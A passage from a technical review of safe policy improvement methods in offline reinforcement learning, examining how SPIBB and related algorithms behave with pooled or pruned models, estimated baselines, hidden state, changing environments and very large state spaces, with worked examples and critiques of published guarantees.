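Engelen and colleagues tried this on a single state-action pair in the 25-state grid. The solver Z3 took six hours to show that the pair could not be deleted, and another solver, cvc5, reached the 12-hour time limit without an answer. At six hours each, checking all 100 pairs would take 25 days. The researchers call the method currently infeasible, though they used default settings and a better encoding might be faster.

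### Large savings, but worse bad runs

Engelen and colleagues tested pooling and the faster form of pruning in five environments, with 1,024 random seeds each and a threshold of 200.

| Environment | States | Pooling reduced the data needed | Pruning reduced the data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | Yes, more than 100-fold | No |
| Resource Gathering | 376 | Yes | No |
| Pac-Man | 498 | No, nothing to pool | Yes, up to 100-fold |
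| Taxi | 501 | Yes | Yes, up to 100-fold |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | 1,321 | Yes, more than 100-fold | No |

The combination worked best in Taxi. However, all 300 of Taxi's unknown parameters describe where the taxi and passenger start, and each occurs only once, so the algorithm must have pooled transitions whose probabilities the model already gives as numbers. Schnitzer and colleagues use such numbers directly, which requires no data.

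In Pac-Man, the only environment where pruning was used alone, it caused no reported drop below the baseline. The baselines in Pac-Man and Taxi took the best action about 95% of the time, so copying them in uncertain states reduced performance only slightly, unlike in the gamble example.

The averages over the worst 10% and 1% of runs show that some policies performed worse than the baseline in Taxi, Resource Gathering and Rock-Paper-Scissors. The shortfalls were larger with pSPIBB than with SPIBB, although the paper also says that pSPIBB is guaranteed to do at least as well. Engelen and colleagues explain that one wrong pooled estimate affects many state-action pairs.

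This can easily happen in Rock-Paper-Scissors. The game lasts 20 rounds, and the opponent favours the move that would have beaten the player's previous one, choosing it with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.3 each. The chance that the wrong reply looks best is about 17% after 200 pooled observations and about 1% after 1,000. If the wrong reply does look best, the policy uses it in every round that follows the same previous move. In the experiment, raising the threshold to 1,000 suppressed the falls, and pooling still saved data.

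Engelen and colleagues also defend the results by noting that every drop in performance was within the allowed loss ζ. For Taxi, they calculate ζ ≈ 2,895 at δ = 0.05. In Simão and Spaan's nearly identical version of Taxi, the scores in the table above range from about −27 to 6, so ζ is almost 90 times the whole range. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, ζ is about 41 at a threshold of 200 and 19 at 1,000. Against the biased opponent, perfect play gains about 2 points per game and the worst play loses about 2, so any policy would stay within even the smaller ζ.

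This defence is therefore empty. Laroche and colleagues also used it in 2019, when they described losses in their own experiments as "predicted by the theory", although the theorem's margin was just as uninformative there.

Pooling could do more for safety if users used the extra observations to meet a higher threshold. Under the inverse-beta bound, the grid in the previous section needed about 12 million observations of each of its 100 pairs. If all the pairs share one probability, 12 million steps in total could be enough, instead of 1.2 billion. At one decision per second, collecting them would take about 139 days instead of 38 years. The proof's problem with uncertain later actions wouldn't arise, because every pair would reach the threshold at the same time.

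### If the assumed structure is wrong

These guarantees all assume the structure is correct, and δ doesn't cover the chance that it isn't. Suppose moves succeed 75% of the time for 95 pairs in a grid, but only 40% of the time for five pairs on ice. If a user assumes one shared probability and the log covers all pairs evenly, the pooled estimate approaches 73%. A route over the ice then looks better than an alternative that succeeds 60% of the time, and switching to it lowers the success rate from 60% to 40%. More data won't correct the error. Leaving out a variable's parent in a factored model has a similar effect, because the estimate averages over cases that differ.

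A user can check for this by comparing the separate estimates before pooling them. For example, about 40 successes in 100 observations of an icy move would be clearly inconsistent with a 73% success rate. But pooling helps most for state-action pairs with very little data, and two observations are too few for this check.

Schnitzer and colleagues' algorithm includes a check on the assumed structure. If no parameter values satisfy all the confidence intervals at once, the structure is probably wrong, because a correct structure would produce this conflict with probability at most δ. The algorithm can then fall back on the separate intervals. Passing the check doesn't prove the structure correct, though. The algorithm pools transitions with identical formulas before the check, so it could miss the mistake in the icy grid.

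Pruning is sensitive to missing outcomes. If the model omits a rare disaster, the lower value may be too high, and if it omits a rare success, the upper value may be too low. Either mistake can cause the algorithm to prune the best action before using any data. Listing extra outcomes that never happen is harmless in the basic test, because it only widens the range between the two values. An omission can be detected only if the missing outcome occurs in the log.

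## What if the baseline is unknown, the state is hidden or the environment changes?

A user who doubts the structural assumptions in the previous section can go back to plain SPIBB. Its safety theorem still assumes that the user knows the baseline's action probabilities, that the baseline collected the log, that the recorded state includes everything relevant, and that the environment stays the same.

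### Estimating an unknown baseline

When people make the decisions, the log shows what they did but not how likely they were to do it. A doctor can't write down the probability of each prescription. Simão and colleagues therefore estimate the baseline from the log as

π̂₀(a | s) = N(s,a) / N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. In states with no visits, every action gets the same probability. SPIBB then treats π̂₀ as the baseline.

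Suppose an SPI algorithm has an allowed loss of ζ and an error probability of δ when the baseline is known. With the estimate, the allowed loss relative to the true baseline becomes

ζ + (2Rmax / (1 − γ)) · √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

with error probability δ + 2δ′. Here n is the number of trajectories, and the user chooses δ′. The number of steps doesn't appear, because steps in the same trajectory depend on each other. A higher threshold N∧ doesn't reduce the extra term either. If it could, a user could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it and expect to match that policy.

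For the 25-state grid with γ = 0.95, Rmax = 1 and δ′ = 0.05, the extra term is about 500/√n, where n is the number of trajectories. With 10,000 trajectories it equals 5, even though no two policies in the grid can differ by more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 25 million trajectories.

In practice the error is much smaller, because the estimate is most accurate in the states that the baseline visits most. Suppose all 10,000 trajectories pass through one state, 1% pass through another, and the baseline takes a given action half the time in both. The estimated probability of that action has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points in the common state and 5 points in the rare one. But the rare state has a hundredth of the weight in the baseline's performance, so its error, though ten times larger, has a tenth of the effect. The proof uses the same idea, comparing how often the true and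 the estimated baseline visit each state-action pair and multiplying the total difference by Rmax.

Two steps of the proof are informal. It applies the SPI guarantee to the estimated baseline π̂₀ as if π̂₀ had generated the log, although π̂₀ depends on the log. It also gives an argument, but not a full proof, that this dependence can only bring π̂₀'s visits closer to those in the log.

Estimating the baseline can even help. In the earlier example with 1,000 untried or barely tried actions that all succeed, SPIBB went wrong because the model gave untried actions a value of zero while the policy still had to take them. The estimated baseline never takes an untried action in a state that the log covers, so the model's success rate is 100%, which is correct. But the estimate also omits rare actions that matter. If the baseline takes an action 5% of the time in a state, 36% of logs with 20 visits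 to that state will contain no example of the action.

### How well estimated baselines work

Simão and colleagues repeated the random-environment test with a strong baseline, using 250,000 runs. On average, SPIBB did slightly better with the estimated baseline than with the true one. In the worst runs on small logs, SPIBB with the estimated baseline did about as badly as the estimated baseline, which performed much worse than the true one. With about 100 or more trajectories, its worst runs were close to those of SPIBB with the true baseline.

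Another experiment used a simulated helicopter, whose state is its position and velocity, and a neural network trained to predict the logged actions. The true baseline scores 2.27. The table shows how many of 1,000 runs beat that score, and the 1% quantile.

| Method | 3,000 steps: beat baseline | 1% quantile | 10,000 steps: beat baseline | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated baseline alone | 0.2% | 0.75 | 3.2% | 1.34 |
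| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 1.90 | 99.2% | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 1.43 | 97.3% | 2.15 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 99.0% | 2.31 | 100% | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 1.71 | 99.6% | 2.47 |
| RaMDP | 0.6% | −0.99 | 87.6% | 0.23 |

With the larger logs, not knowing the baseline did little harm. With the smaller ones, SPIBB failed to beat the true baseline in 42% of runs, though it was still far safer than RaMDP, which doesn't use a baseline.

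Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, also found that SPIBB's worst runs got worse with an estimated baseline, on a 10 × 10 grid with at most 500 trajectories. Their method, DPRL, doesn't need the estimate. It recommends an action in a state only if the log has at least N∧ observations of that action there and the action's average logged return is at least the state's average. If no action qualifies, it returns "defer", and the doctor or existing controller decides as before. The new policy therefore matches the baseline exactly in those states, even when the baseline is unknown.

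DPRL's allowed loss is

ζ = (Vmax / (1 − γ)) · √( ln(C/δ) / N∧ )

where C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ observations. For the 25-state grid at ζ = δ = 0.1, the threshold is about 276,000 even if all 100 pairs qualify, less than 1% of SPIBB's 32 million. Much of the saving comes from bounding average returns instead of whole distributions over next states, as Adv-Soft-SPIBB does. On records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, a version for continuous states deferred more than 95% of the time. It was the only method tested whose estimated performance was above the clinicians', but that estimate came from old logs, not from treating patients.

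Deferring doesn't suit a system that must run alone, because there is no one to defer to. Most SPI papers still assume a known baseline. Galesloot and colleagues did in 2026, though they noted that the user can estimate the baseline instead.

### Logs from another policy

Sometimes the user knows the baseline but has logs from a different policy, such as an older controller. In Laroche and colleagues' 2019 grid test, using uniformly random logs made SPIBB slightly unsafe at low thresholds when the logs were small. RaMDP also lost its advantage over basic offline learning, and HCPI had more difficulty improving on the baseline.

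SPIBB's convergence theorem still holds, but the bound on the model's errors doesn't, because the log may not record what happens when the baseline makes the later choices.

HCPI can handle such logs if the user knows the action probabilities of the policy that collected them, because it divides by those probabilities. It must then also estimate the baseline's performance. ARMOR, which maximises the worst-case gain across all models that fit the log, doesn't need the logging policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells. The logging policy always goes left and gets a reward of 0.1. The baseline always goes right and gets a reward of 1, which doesn't appear in the log. One model that fits the log gives a high reward for going right, and in that model any policy that doesn't go right does worse than the baseline. ARMOR therefore copies the baseline.

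This safety result instead assumes that the true environment is among the models considered. Bhardwaj and colleagues also bound the gap to the best well-covered policy, but this bound weakens as the log's coverage of the baseline gets worse.

A log of several people's decisions falls between these cases. If ten doctors treated the patients, the estimated baseline is a blend of all ten, so a policy that matches it could still be worse than the best doctor.

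### When the log doesn't show the full state

Partial observability is a more serious problem, because more data may not help. Suppose each trajectory starts in one of two rooms that look identical. The exit is on the left in one room and on the right in the other, and trying the wrong side leaves the agent in place. The baseline picks a side at random each time, so it eventually gets out. With a reward of 1 for leaving and γ = 0.95, its performance is 0.95.

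The log records both rooms as the same state, in which each action succeeds about half the time. In the estimated model, always going left therefore gets out eventually and also scores about 0.95. In reality, this policy gets stuck forever in half the trajectories and scores 0.5. SPIBB picks whichever side did slightly better in the log and loses almost half of the baseline's performance. Both actions have plenty of observations, so no reasonable threshold prevents this.

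A partially observable MDP (POMDP) describes problems where the agent receives only an observation z of the environment's state, and z may be incomplete or noisy. The full history of observations and actions could serve as the state, but there are infinitely many histories, and most occur at most once in a log.

*Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) makes the problem finite by giving the policy a limited memory. The policy is a finite-state controller, which has a finite set of memory nodes. The current node and observation determine the probability of each action, and the current node, observation and action determine the next node. For instance, the nodes could record the last two observations.

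Their method works as follows:

1. Run the logged observations and actions through the memory rule, so that every step gets a memory node n.
2. Treat each combination of node and observation, ⟨n, z⟩, as a state, and estimate an ordinary MDP from the counts.
3. Run SPIBB on this MDP. The new policy keeps the memory rule and changes only the action probabilities.

In the two-room example, remembering the last attempt is enough. After a failed attempt on the left, going right always works, and the log shows this. The resulting policy needs at most two attempts and scores 0.975.

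The guarantee assumes that some finite memory length k is sufficient. Precisely, every history longer than k must be equivalent to one of length at most k, with the same expected reward for every action and the same probabilities of what follows. Under this assumption, the combinations ⟨n, z⟩ form a true MDP, and SPIBB's theorem applies with

ζ = (4Vmax / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) · ln( 2|N × Z||A| 2^|Z| / δ ) ) − estimated gain

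where |Z| is the number of observations and |N × Z| the number of combinations. The exponent is |Z| because the memory rule is deterministic, so the next observation alone determines the next combination.

More memory therefore barely raises the threshold, but it spreads the data thinly. With ten possible observations, four actions and δ = 0.1, extending the memory from two observations to three increases the number of possible combinations from 1,210 to 13,310. The logarithm in the threshold grows by only 13%, but the logged data has to cover 11 times as many combinations.

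### How much memory is enough?

Simão, Suilen and Jansen tested this on three standard problems, with 500 logs for each setting. A memory of two observations nearly satisfies the assumption in a maze where the agent sees only the walls around it. There, SPIBB reliably improved on the baseline even with a threshold of 5, except in the worst 1% of runs.

In the other two problems, no finite memory satisfies the assumption. In one of them, Tiger, an agent chooses between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which gives a noisy hint. If each hint is correct 85% of the time, opening the door indicated by one hint has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, compared with about +6.7 after two hints that agree. Each further hint changes the odds, so a policy that remembers only the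 last few observations always loses some information.

With a memory of two, SPIBB was slightly unreliable at low thresholds in these problems, and a higher threshold or more memory fixed it. SPIBB failed more seriously on the third problem, Voicemail, in which a machine must decide whether to save or delete a message and can ask the user, who sometimes gives a misleading answer. When neither policy had any memory of earlier observations, SPIBB fell well below the baseline, and raising the threshold to 50 did not fix this. As the logs grew, SPIBB settled on a deterministic policy that was worse than the random baseline, much as in the example with two rooms, because the baseline's randomness had partly made up for the missing memory. The improvement became reliable again when the new policy could remember one more observation than the baseline.

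SPIBB's fallback thus protects against too little data but not against a wrong definition of the state. SPIBB copies the baseline and does no harm when the log is short, but it relies on the wrong model when the log is long.

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) also uses finite-state controllers. It shows that they are sufficient for requirements that a policy stay safe with at least a given probability, but it doesn't compare the policy with a baseline. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) applies SPIBB's fallback to games, where a variable can be hidden even if the whole board is visible. It points out that an opponent who picks a strategy before each game and keeps to it adds such a variable.

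### When the baseline used information that the log lacks

Memory can't help if the decision-makers saw something that nobody recorded. Suppose half the patients are severely ill, and the doctor can see which ones, but the log doesn't record it. Treatment raises survival from 50% to 70% for severe cases and from 90% to 95% for mild ones. The doctor treats only the severe cases, so overall survival is 80%.

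In the log, 70% of treated patients and 90% of untreated patients survive. SPIBB therefore selects a policy that never treats anyone, with a predicted survival rate of 90%, but the actual rate falls to 70%. HCPI makes the same mistake because, in the log, the doctor appears to treat half of the patients at random.

Simão, Suilen and Jansen rule out confounding by assuming that the baseline's choices depend only on the recorded history. This assumption is realistic for a software controller whose inputs are all in the log, but much less so for a doctor.

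### When the environment changes

All the guarantees so far, including HCPI's, apply to the environment that produced the log. Suppose a delivery company made 10,000 trips last year on its usual route, with 60% on time, and 10,000 on a new route, with 75% on time. Hoeffding's inequality with a total error probability of 5% puts the usual route's true rate below 61.4% and the new one's above 73.6%, so the company switches. In January, roadworks reduce the new route's rate to 50% and leave the usual one unchanged. The company's on-time rate is now 10 percentage points lower than if it had kept its usual route.

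No one could have predicted this failure from the log. Logging a million trips would have tightened the bounds without reducing the loss. The 5% failure probability covers unlucky logs from last year's environment, but this failure happens with every log.

If the environment can change in any way at all, no method can give a guarantee. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, considered limiting how much the transition probabilities can change from one trajectory to the next. But even if the L1 distance is at most 0.01, so that at most half a percent of the probability moves, performance can change by

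γRmax · 0.01 / (1 − γ)²

per trajectory. At γ = 0.95 and Rmax = 1 this is 3.8, and the whole range of possible performance is 40. After 11 trajectories the limit rules out nothing.

They therefore make an assumption about performance itself. The performance of every policy must follow a smooth trend over time:

performance in trajectory i = w₁φ₁(i) + w₂φ₂(i) + … + w_dφ_d(i)

The functions φ, such as sine and cosine waves of different lengths, are fixed in advance, and the weights w can differ between policies. The model allows independent random variation around the trend. Using a single constant function gives the usual assumption that nothing changes.

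SPIN extends HCPI's procedure of choosing a candidate policy on one part of the log and testing it on the other. For each past trajectory, it uses importance sampling to estimate what the candidate would have earned at the time. It then fits a trend to these estimates by regression and extends it to the future date of interest. SPIN does the same for the baseline and approves the candidate only if the lower bound on the candidate's performance at that date is above the upper bound on the baseline's.

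Suppose a candidate would have scored 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 in the last four quarters, while the baseline scored 0.62 throughout. The candidate's average is 0.725, so a test that ignores time favours it. A straight-line trend predicts that the candidate will score 0.60 next quarter, below the baseline's 0.62.

SPIN computes the bounds with the wild bootstrap. This method takes the differences between the estimates and the fitted trend, flips the sign of each at random, adds them back to the trend and fits the trend again. Repeating this many times shows how much the forecast could vary by chance. The bounds have the right error rate only in the limit of a very long log, so SPIN's guarantee is weaker than the one from HCPI's truncated bound.

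Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests vary with the seasons. The permitted error rate was 5%. The table shows how often each method deployed a policy worse than the baseline, averaged over many settings.

| Speed of change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, but no safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Safety test that ignores change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
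| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |

The test that ignores change failed most often when the change was slowest, because slow changes leave its bounds narrow and wrong. Fast changes make the estimates vary more, which widens the bounds, so the test approves fewer policies. SPIN's failure rate stayed near 5% but exceeded it at the two higher speeds. It also stayed near 5% in a diabetes simulator where the trend assumption didn't hold exactly.

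SPIN can't handle sudden changes, such as roadworks, damage to a robot or a new sensor. It also assumes that the policy's own actions don't cause the change, which excludes cases where users tire of a recommender because of what it shows them. Since it relies on importance sampling, it has the same trouble with long horizons as HCPI.

Giving recent data more weight is simpler than forecasting, but *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) notes that it leads to significant bias when the target date is far in the future. Many recent methods still assume that the environment does not change. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) lists this assumption among its limitations and warns that a large enough shift could make its results misleading.

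### Which assumptions can the log test?

A user who knows the baseline can test whether it collected the log by comparing its action probabilities with the logged action frequencies. The log in the earlier four-action example would fail this test because it has far too few trials of action 3. The test has little power in states with few visits.

A test on the log can also show that the memory is too short. If older observations or actions help predict the next observation or reward, the current definition of the state is missing relevant information. In the two-room example, going right works about half the time overall but always works after a failed attempt on the left. The test can only cover histories that occur often enough to compare, so it may miss a dependence on events long ago.

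If the log has dates, the user can also look for past changes by comparing early and late data. Chandak and colleagues suggest goodness-of-fit tests to check whether the assumed trend matches the estimates. Small changes are easy to miss. With 1,000 trials in each half of a log and a success rate of about 60%, the difference between the halves has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so a drop of two points would look like chance.

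Some changes are also visible as they happen. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a study that moves from one hospital to another halfway through. The researchers can see from the patients' ages that the population has changed, and reweight the old data to match. Reweighting corrects for changes in who the patients are, but not for changes in how a given patient responds to treatment.

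No one can tell from the log alone whether the baseline used unrecorded information. In the treatment example, half of the patients received treatment, and 70% of them survived, compared with 90% of the others. A doctor who gave a harmful drug to half of the patients at random would produce the same log. Treating no one would then raise survival from 80% to 90%, whereas in the original example it lowers survival to 70%. To tell these cases apart, the user has to ask how the doctor decides or run a randomised trial.

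No test on the log can show that the environment will stay the same after the new policy is deployed, or that a past trend will continue. Showing either requires data collected after deployment.

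## Does the method work when there are too many states to count?

SPIBB can change the policy only for state-action pairs that appear in the log at least a threshold number of times. A network of 35 computers, each working or broken, has 2³⁵ states, or about 34 billion. If the operator can restart one machine or none at each step, there are 1.2 trillion state-action pairs, and a log of 75,000 steps leaves nearly every count at zero. If the state is a list of real numbers, such as a position and a velocity, the same state rarely occurs twice, so almost every count is zero or one. With any threshold above 1, SPIBB then returns the baseline almost everywhere.

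The estimated model also becomes too large to write down. A full table of its transition probabilities has |S|²|A| entries, or about 4 × 10²² for this network. SPIBB's safety theorem doesn't help either, because the threshold it requires grows with the number of states and is infinite when there are infinitely many.

### Counting similar states

Laroche and colleagues' 2019 paper included a version of SPIBB for such problems, SPIBB-DQN. It builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to predict the value Q(s,a) of each action. For a logged transition with reward r and next state s′, Laroche and colleagues train the network towards the target

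y = r + γ Σ π₀(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) + γ β(s′) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the uncertain actions in s′ and the maximum over the well-observed ones. As before, β(s′) is the baseline's total probability for the well-observed actions. An ordinary DQN uses the maximum over all actions, so in the earlier four-action example it would assign the state a value of 0.9, based on an action with six trials. The SPIBB target gives 0.68.

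This training needs no table of transition probabilities. In a finite MDP, only one set of values satisfies the targets, and it is the set SPIBB would compute from the estimated model.

To decide which actions are uncertain, SPIBB-DQN uses a pseudo-count, an estimate of how much relevant experience the log contains. It adds up the similarity between the current state s and each logged state sᵢ in which the same action was taken:

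Ñ(s,a) = Σ max( 0, 1 − distance(s, sᵢ) )

Three logged uses of an action at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4 contribute 0.8, 0.5 and 0, for a pseudo-count of 1.3.

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB-DQN on the simulated helicopter task. The helicopter has nine actions, which apply forward, backward or no thrust along each of two axes. Its reward is −1 if it flies too fast and otherwise depends on where it leaves the area. The baseline was a partly trained DQN with some randomness added. They did 300 runs with logs of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions.

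An ordinary DQN performed much worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average with any threshold of 1 or more, and in the worst 10% of runs with a threshold of 8 or more. RaMDP, which penalises rarely tried actions, didn't succeed with any of the penalties tested. SPIBB-DQN also improved on the baseline when the helicopter's movements were noisier, but it had less room to improve when they were less noisy, because the baseline then flew better.

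These results come without a safety guarantee. The theorem about the targets applies only to finite MDPs, and a neural network may not fit the targets accurately. The pseudo-count also relies on an action having similar effects in nearby states. Near the helicopter's speed limit, the same thrust can be harmless in one state and end the flight in another only 0.1 away, yet an observation of either state counts as 0.9 of an observation of the other. Pseudo-counts also depend on the units. Recording positions and speeds in units a tenth as large would multiply every distance by ten and reduce most pseudo-counts to zero. Laroche and colleagues call their formula a heuristic and chose a task where distance between states is meaningful.

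### Planning only for the current state

A system with billions of states visits very few of them in practice. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) therefore computes the policy only for the system's current state. Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method behind the Go program AlphaGo, simulates many possible futures from that state and records the average return after each action.

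Their algorithm, MCTS-SPIBB, applies SPIBB's rule at every step of every simulation:

1. With probability 1 − β(s), take an uncertain action, chosen in proportion to the baseline's probabilities.
2. Otherwise, take the well-observed action with the highest average return so far plus a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried.
3. Draw the next state from the frequencies in the log.

After the last simulation, the algorithm applies SPIBB's update rule to the current state, using the average returns as value estimates. The system takes one action from the resulting policy, and the search starts again from the next state.

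Castellini and colleagues prove that this policy approaches SPIBB's as the number of simulations m grows, so SPIBB's safety theorem applies in the limit. With L uncertain and K well-observed actions in each state and a search D steps deep, their bound on the error in the state's estimated value is proportional to

LᴰKᴰ (1 + ln m) / m

With two actions of each kind and a depth of 20, LᴰKᴰ is about 10¹². The experiments used at most 10,000 simulations, so the bound gives no guarantee about their results.

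In practice, the search came close to SPIBB much sooner. With 10,000 simulations, the two methods performed almost identically on the 5 × 5 grid and a network of seven machines, and neither fell below the baseline. This test used only 20 logs of each size, so a method that failed on 5% of logs would still have had a 36% chance of passing.

On a laptop, SPIBB could handle 10 machines, or 12 with a more efficient way of computing values. MCTS-SPIBB handled 35 and improved on the baseline, taking about 12 seconds per decision. A follow-up, *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement*, adds SDP-SPIBB, which makes SPIBB's dynamic programming more scalable instead of replacing it with search.

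Tree search reduces computation, but it doesn't make up for missing data. Castellini and colleagues report that only 4% of actions were well observed in the 35-machine network, even when five observations were enough to qualify. This figure can't refer to all 1.2 trillion state-action pairs, since 5,000 trajectories of 15 steps, the length in their other tests, could include at most 15,000 pairs five times each. If it is an average over the states the system visits, about 1.4 of the 36 actions were well observed per state. SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there are well observed, so it must copy the baseline in many states.

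### Many agents

The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Sixteen drones with ten actions each have 10¹⁶ joint actions, too many for a search to try each one even once. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) addresses both the amount of data needed and the size of the search by assuming that each agent interacts directly with only a few others.

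The algorithm counts local events, as in the factored models described earlier, and treats a joint action as uncertain if any agent's part of it is uncertain. During the search, it first draws a joint action from the baseline and keeps it if it is uncertain. Otherwise, it looks for the best well-observed joint action with Max-Plus, a procedure in which neighbouring agents repeatedly exchange estimates of how good each of their own actions would be.

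The safety theorem has the same form as the one for factored SPIBB, but it needs further assumptions. The number of simulations must go to infinity, and the value of a joint action must split into terms for single agents and pairs. The search's bonus for rarely tried actions must split the same way without preventing convergence, and whether it can is an open problem. Max-Plus must also find the best joint action, which it is guaranteed to do only if the graph of interactions has no loops. One main test used machines in a ring, and the other used drones whose interactions can form several loops. An exact alternative to Max-Plus allows loops but was already too slow with 16 machines.

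The largest machine test had about 10³⁰ states and 10⁹ joint actions, and the largest drone test had about 10⁴¹ states and 10¹⁶ joint actions. With eight machines, the new method scored about 22, compared with 13 for MCTS-SPIBB and 12 for the baseline. With 16 drones, it raised the score from 454 to 748.

The evidence on safety is weaker. With eight drones and a log of only 50 trajectories, the method scored 412. Bianchi and colleagues describe this as similar to the baseline, but the baseline scored 458 in their other test with eight drones. Without SPIBB's rule, the same search scored 372. They also report the worst 15% of 100 runs, but these seem to be repeated runs of a policy learned from one log. If so, the figure measures how much results vary when that policy is used and leaves out the risk that an unlucky log produces a bad policy.

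### Guarantees for methods that penalise values

Most deep offline methods don't use a threshold or the baseline's probabilities. They train a network to estimate values and push its estimates down where the log offers little support. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, adds this penalty to the network's usual training error:

α × (average Q of the new policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions)

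Training therefore lowers the values of actions that the new policy favours more than the log does. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, penalise states instead of actions. In the finite case, each round of their calculation subtracts

α ( d(s)/d_log(s) − 1 )

from the value of state s, where d_log(s) is the state's share of the log and d(s) its share in a distribution of states that may lie outside the log. A state that is twice as common under d as in the log loses α each round, and one that is half as common gains α/2.

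Both papers prove an improvement theorem in the same form as SPIBB's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy performs no worse than the estimated baseline minus ζ, where

ζ = 2 ( C_r/(1 − γ) + γRmax C_P/(1 − γ)² ) × E[ c(s) √( Σ π(a | s)² / π₀(a | s) ) ] − estimated gain

The constants C_r and C_P come from bounds on errors in the rewards and transitions. E averages over the states that the new policy visits in the estimated model. In CQL's version, c(s) is √(|A|/n(s)), where n(s) is the number of logged visits to state s.

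The square root inside the average measures how far the new policy departs from the baseline. It equals 1 if the two policies are the same, and 10 if the new policy always takes an action that the baseline takes 1% of the time, because the log contains that action in only 1% of visits to the state. SPIBB would keep such an action at its baseline probability until its count reached the threshold. Here the new policy may take it more often, but doing so increases ζ.

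The two kinds of ζ depend on the data similarly. Suppose the log has 10,000 visits to each state of the 25-state grid, the baseline takes all four actions equally often, δ = 0.05 and Rmax = 1. If the rewards are known and the new policy equals the baseline, the CQL formula gives a ζ of about 107. SPIBB's formula gives 229 with a threshold of 2,500, which is the count of every state-action pair in this log. Neither value is informative, because no two policies can differ by more than 40 under this bound on the rewards.

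Researchers built these methods for problems in which the formula can't give a useful number. The state of a simulated robot is a list of real numbers, so n(s) is almost always 0 or 1, and the usual bound for C_P is infinite. Chen, Yan and colleagues treat the error term of an untried pair as "a large yet finite value", which keeps the formula defined but has no statistical basis. The experiments in both papers compare average benchmark scores and don't check a calculated ζ.

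### Guarantees without counts

Another line of theory replaces counts with assumptions about the value functions that a network can represent. One algorithm in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* evaluates the current policy with the most pessimistic value function that fits the log well. It then shifts the policy gradually towards actions with higher values and repeats. This pessimism lets the learned policy roughly match or beat any policy that the log covers well, however many states there are. A baseline that collected the log is always well covered.

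Adversarially trained actor-critic (ATAC), a 2022 method by Cheng, Xie and colleagues, aims more directly at the baseline. It trains two networks against each other. The critic looks for a value function f that fits the log and makes the policy look as bad as possible compared with the logged actions. The policy then maximises

average over the log of [ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ]

where f(s, π) is the average value of the policy's own actions in s. This is the worst-case gain over the baseline from the earlier section on error bounds, with value functions in place of models. The same argument shows that the policy is no worse than the baseline, provided that the critic's choices include the policy's true value function.

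This argument holds for any weight on fitting the log, because the true value function fits the log perfectly and so its penalty is zero. That matters to an operator who can't tune the weight in the real environment. But the proof assumes unlimited data, a suitable set of value functions and an exact solution to the contest between the networks. With a finite log, the guarantee again includes an error term. ARMOR, described earlier, is ATAC's model-based successor.

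A network can also compress the state before learning begins. Zang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Prior Representation Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train an encoder to predict the logged actions and then learn a policy from its output. They prove that

new performance ≥ baseline's performance + estimated gain − ε_Δ − ε_β

where ε_Δ is the error in the estimated gain and ε_β is the loss from imitating the baseline imperfectly. The encoder therefore adds only the second error. But the theorem assumes that some other method keeps ε_Δ small, which is the hard part with too many states to count. Strictly, that method can't estimate values from the compressed state either, because the encoder may merge two states where the baseline acts alike but the consequences differ. In practice, Zang and colleagues found the compressed state useful for this as well, except when the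 baseline acted uniformly at random and so gave the encoder nothing to learn.

### Safe updates with a learned world model

In Delgrange and colleagues' example, merging states can make the policy worse. A network treats a common state and a rare state as the same because the baseline nearly always takes the same action in both and gets similar results. A second action earns 2 in the common state but loses 20 in the rare one, which occurs 10% of the time. If the algorithm finds the reward of 2 before the loss of 20 while exploring, it may switch to the second action in both states. The average is then 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2, which is worse than before.

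Their remedy is to change the policy in small steps. In DeepSPI, Delgrange and colleagues learn a policy together with a world model, a network that predicts rewards and next states in a compressed form. Each update may multiply the probability of any action by at most a factor D, which must be below 1/γ. The new policy then can't visit poorly modelled states much more often than the old one did. Its true gain is at least its gain in the world model minus

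ζ = T̄ ( L_R/γ + K L_P ) × ( 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) )

T̄ is the average episode length, L_R and L_P are the world model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states, and K limits how fast values can change between similar compressed states. The formula doesn't depend on counts or the number of states, so it also applies to images.

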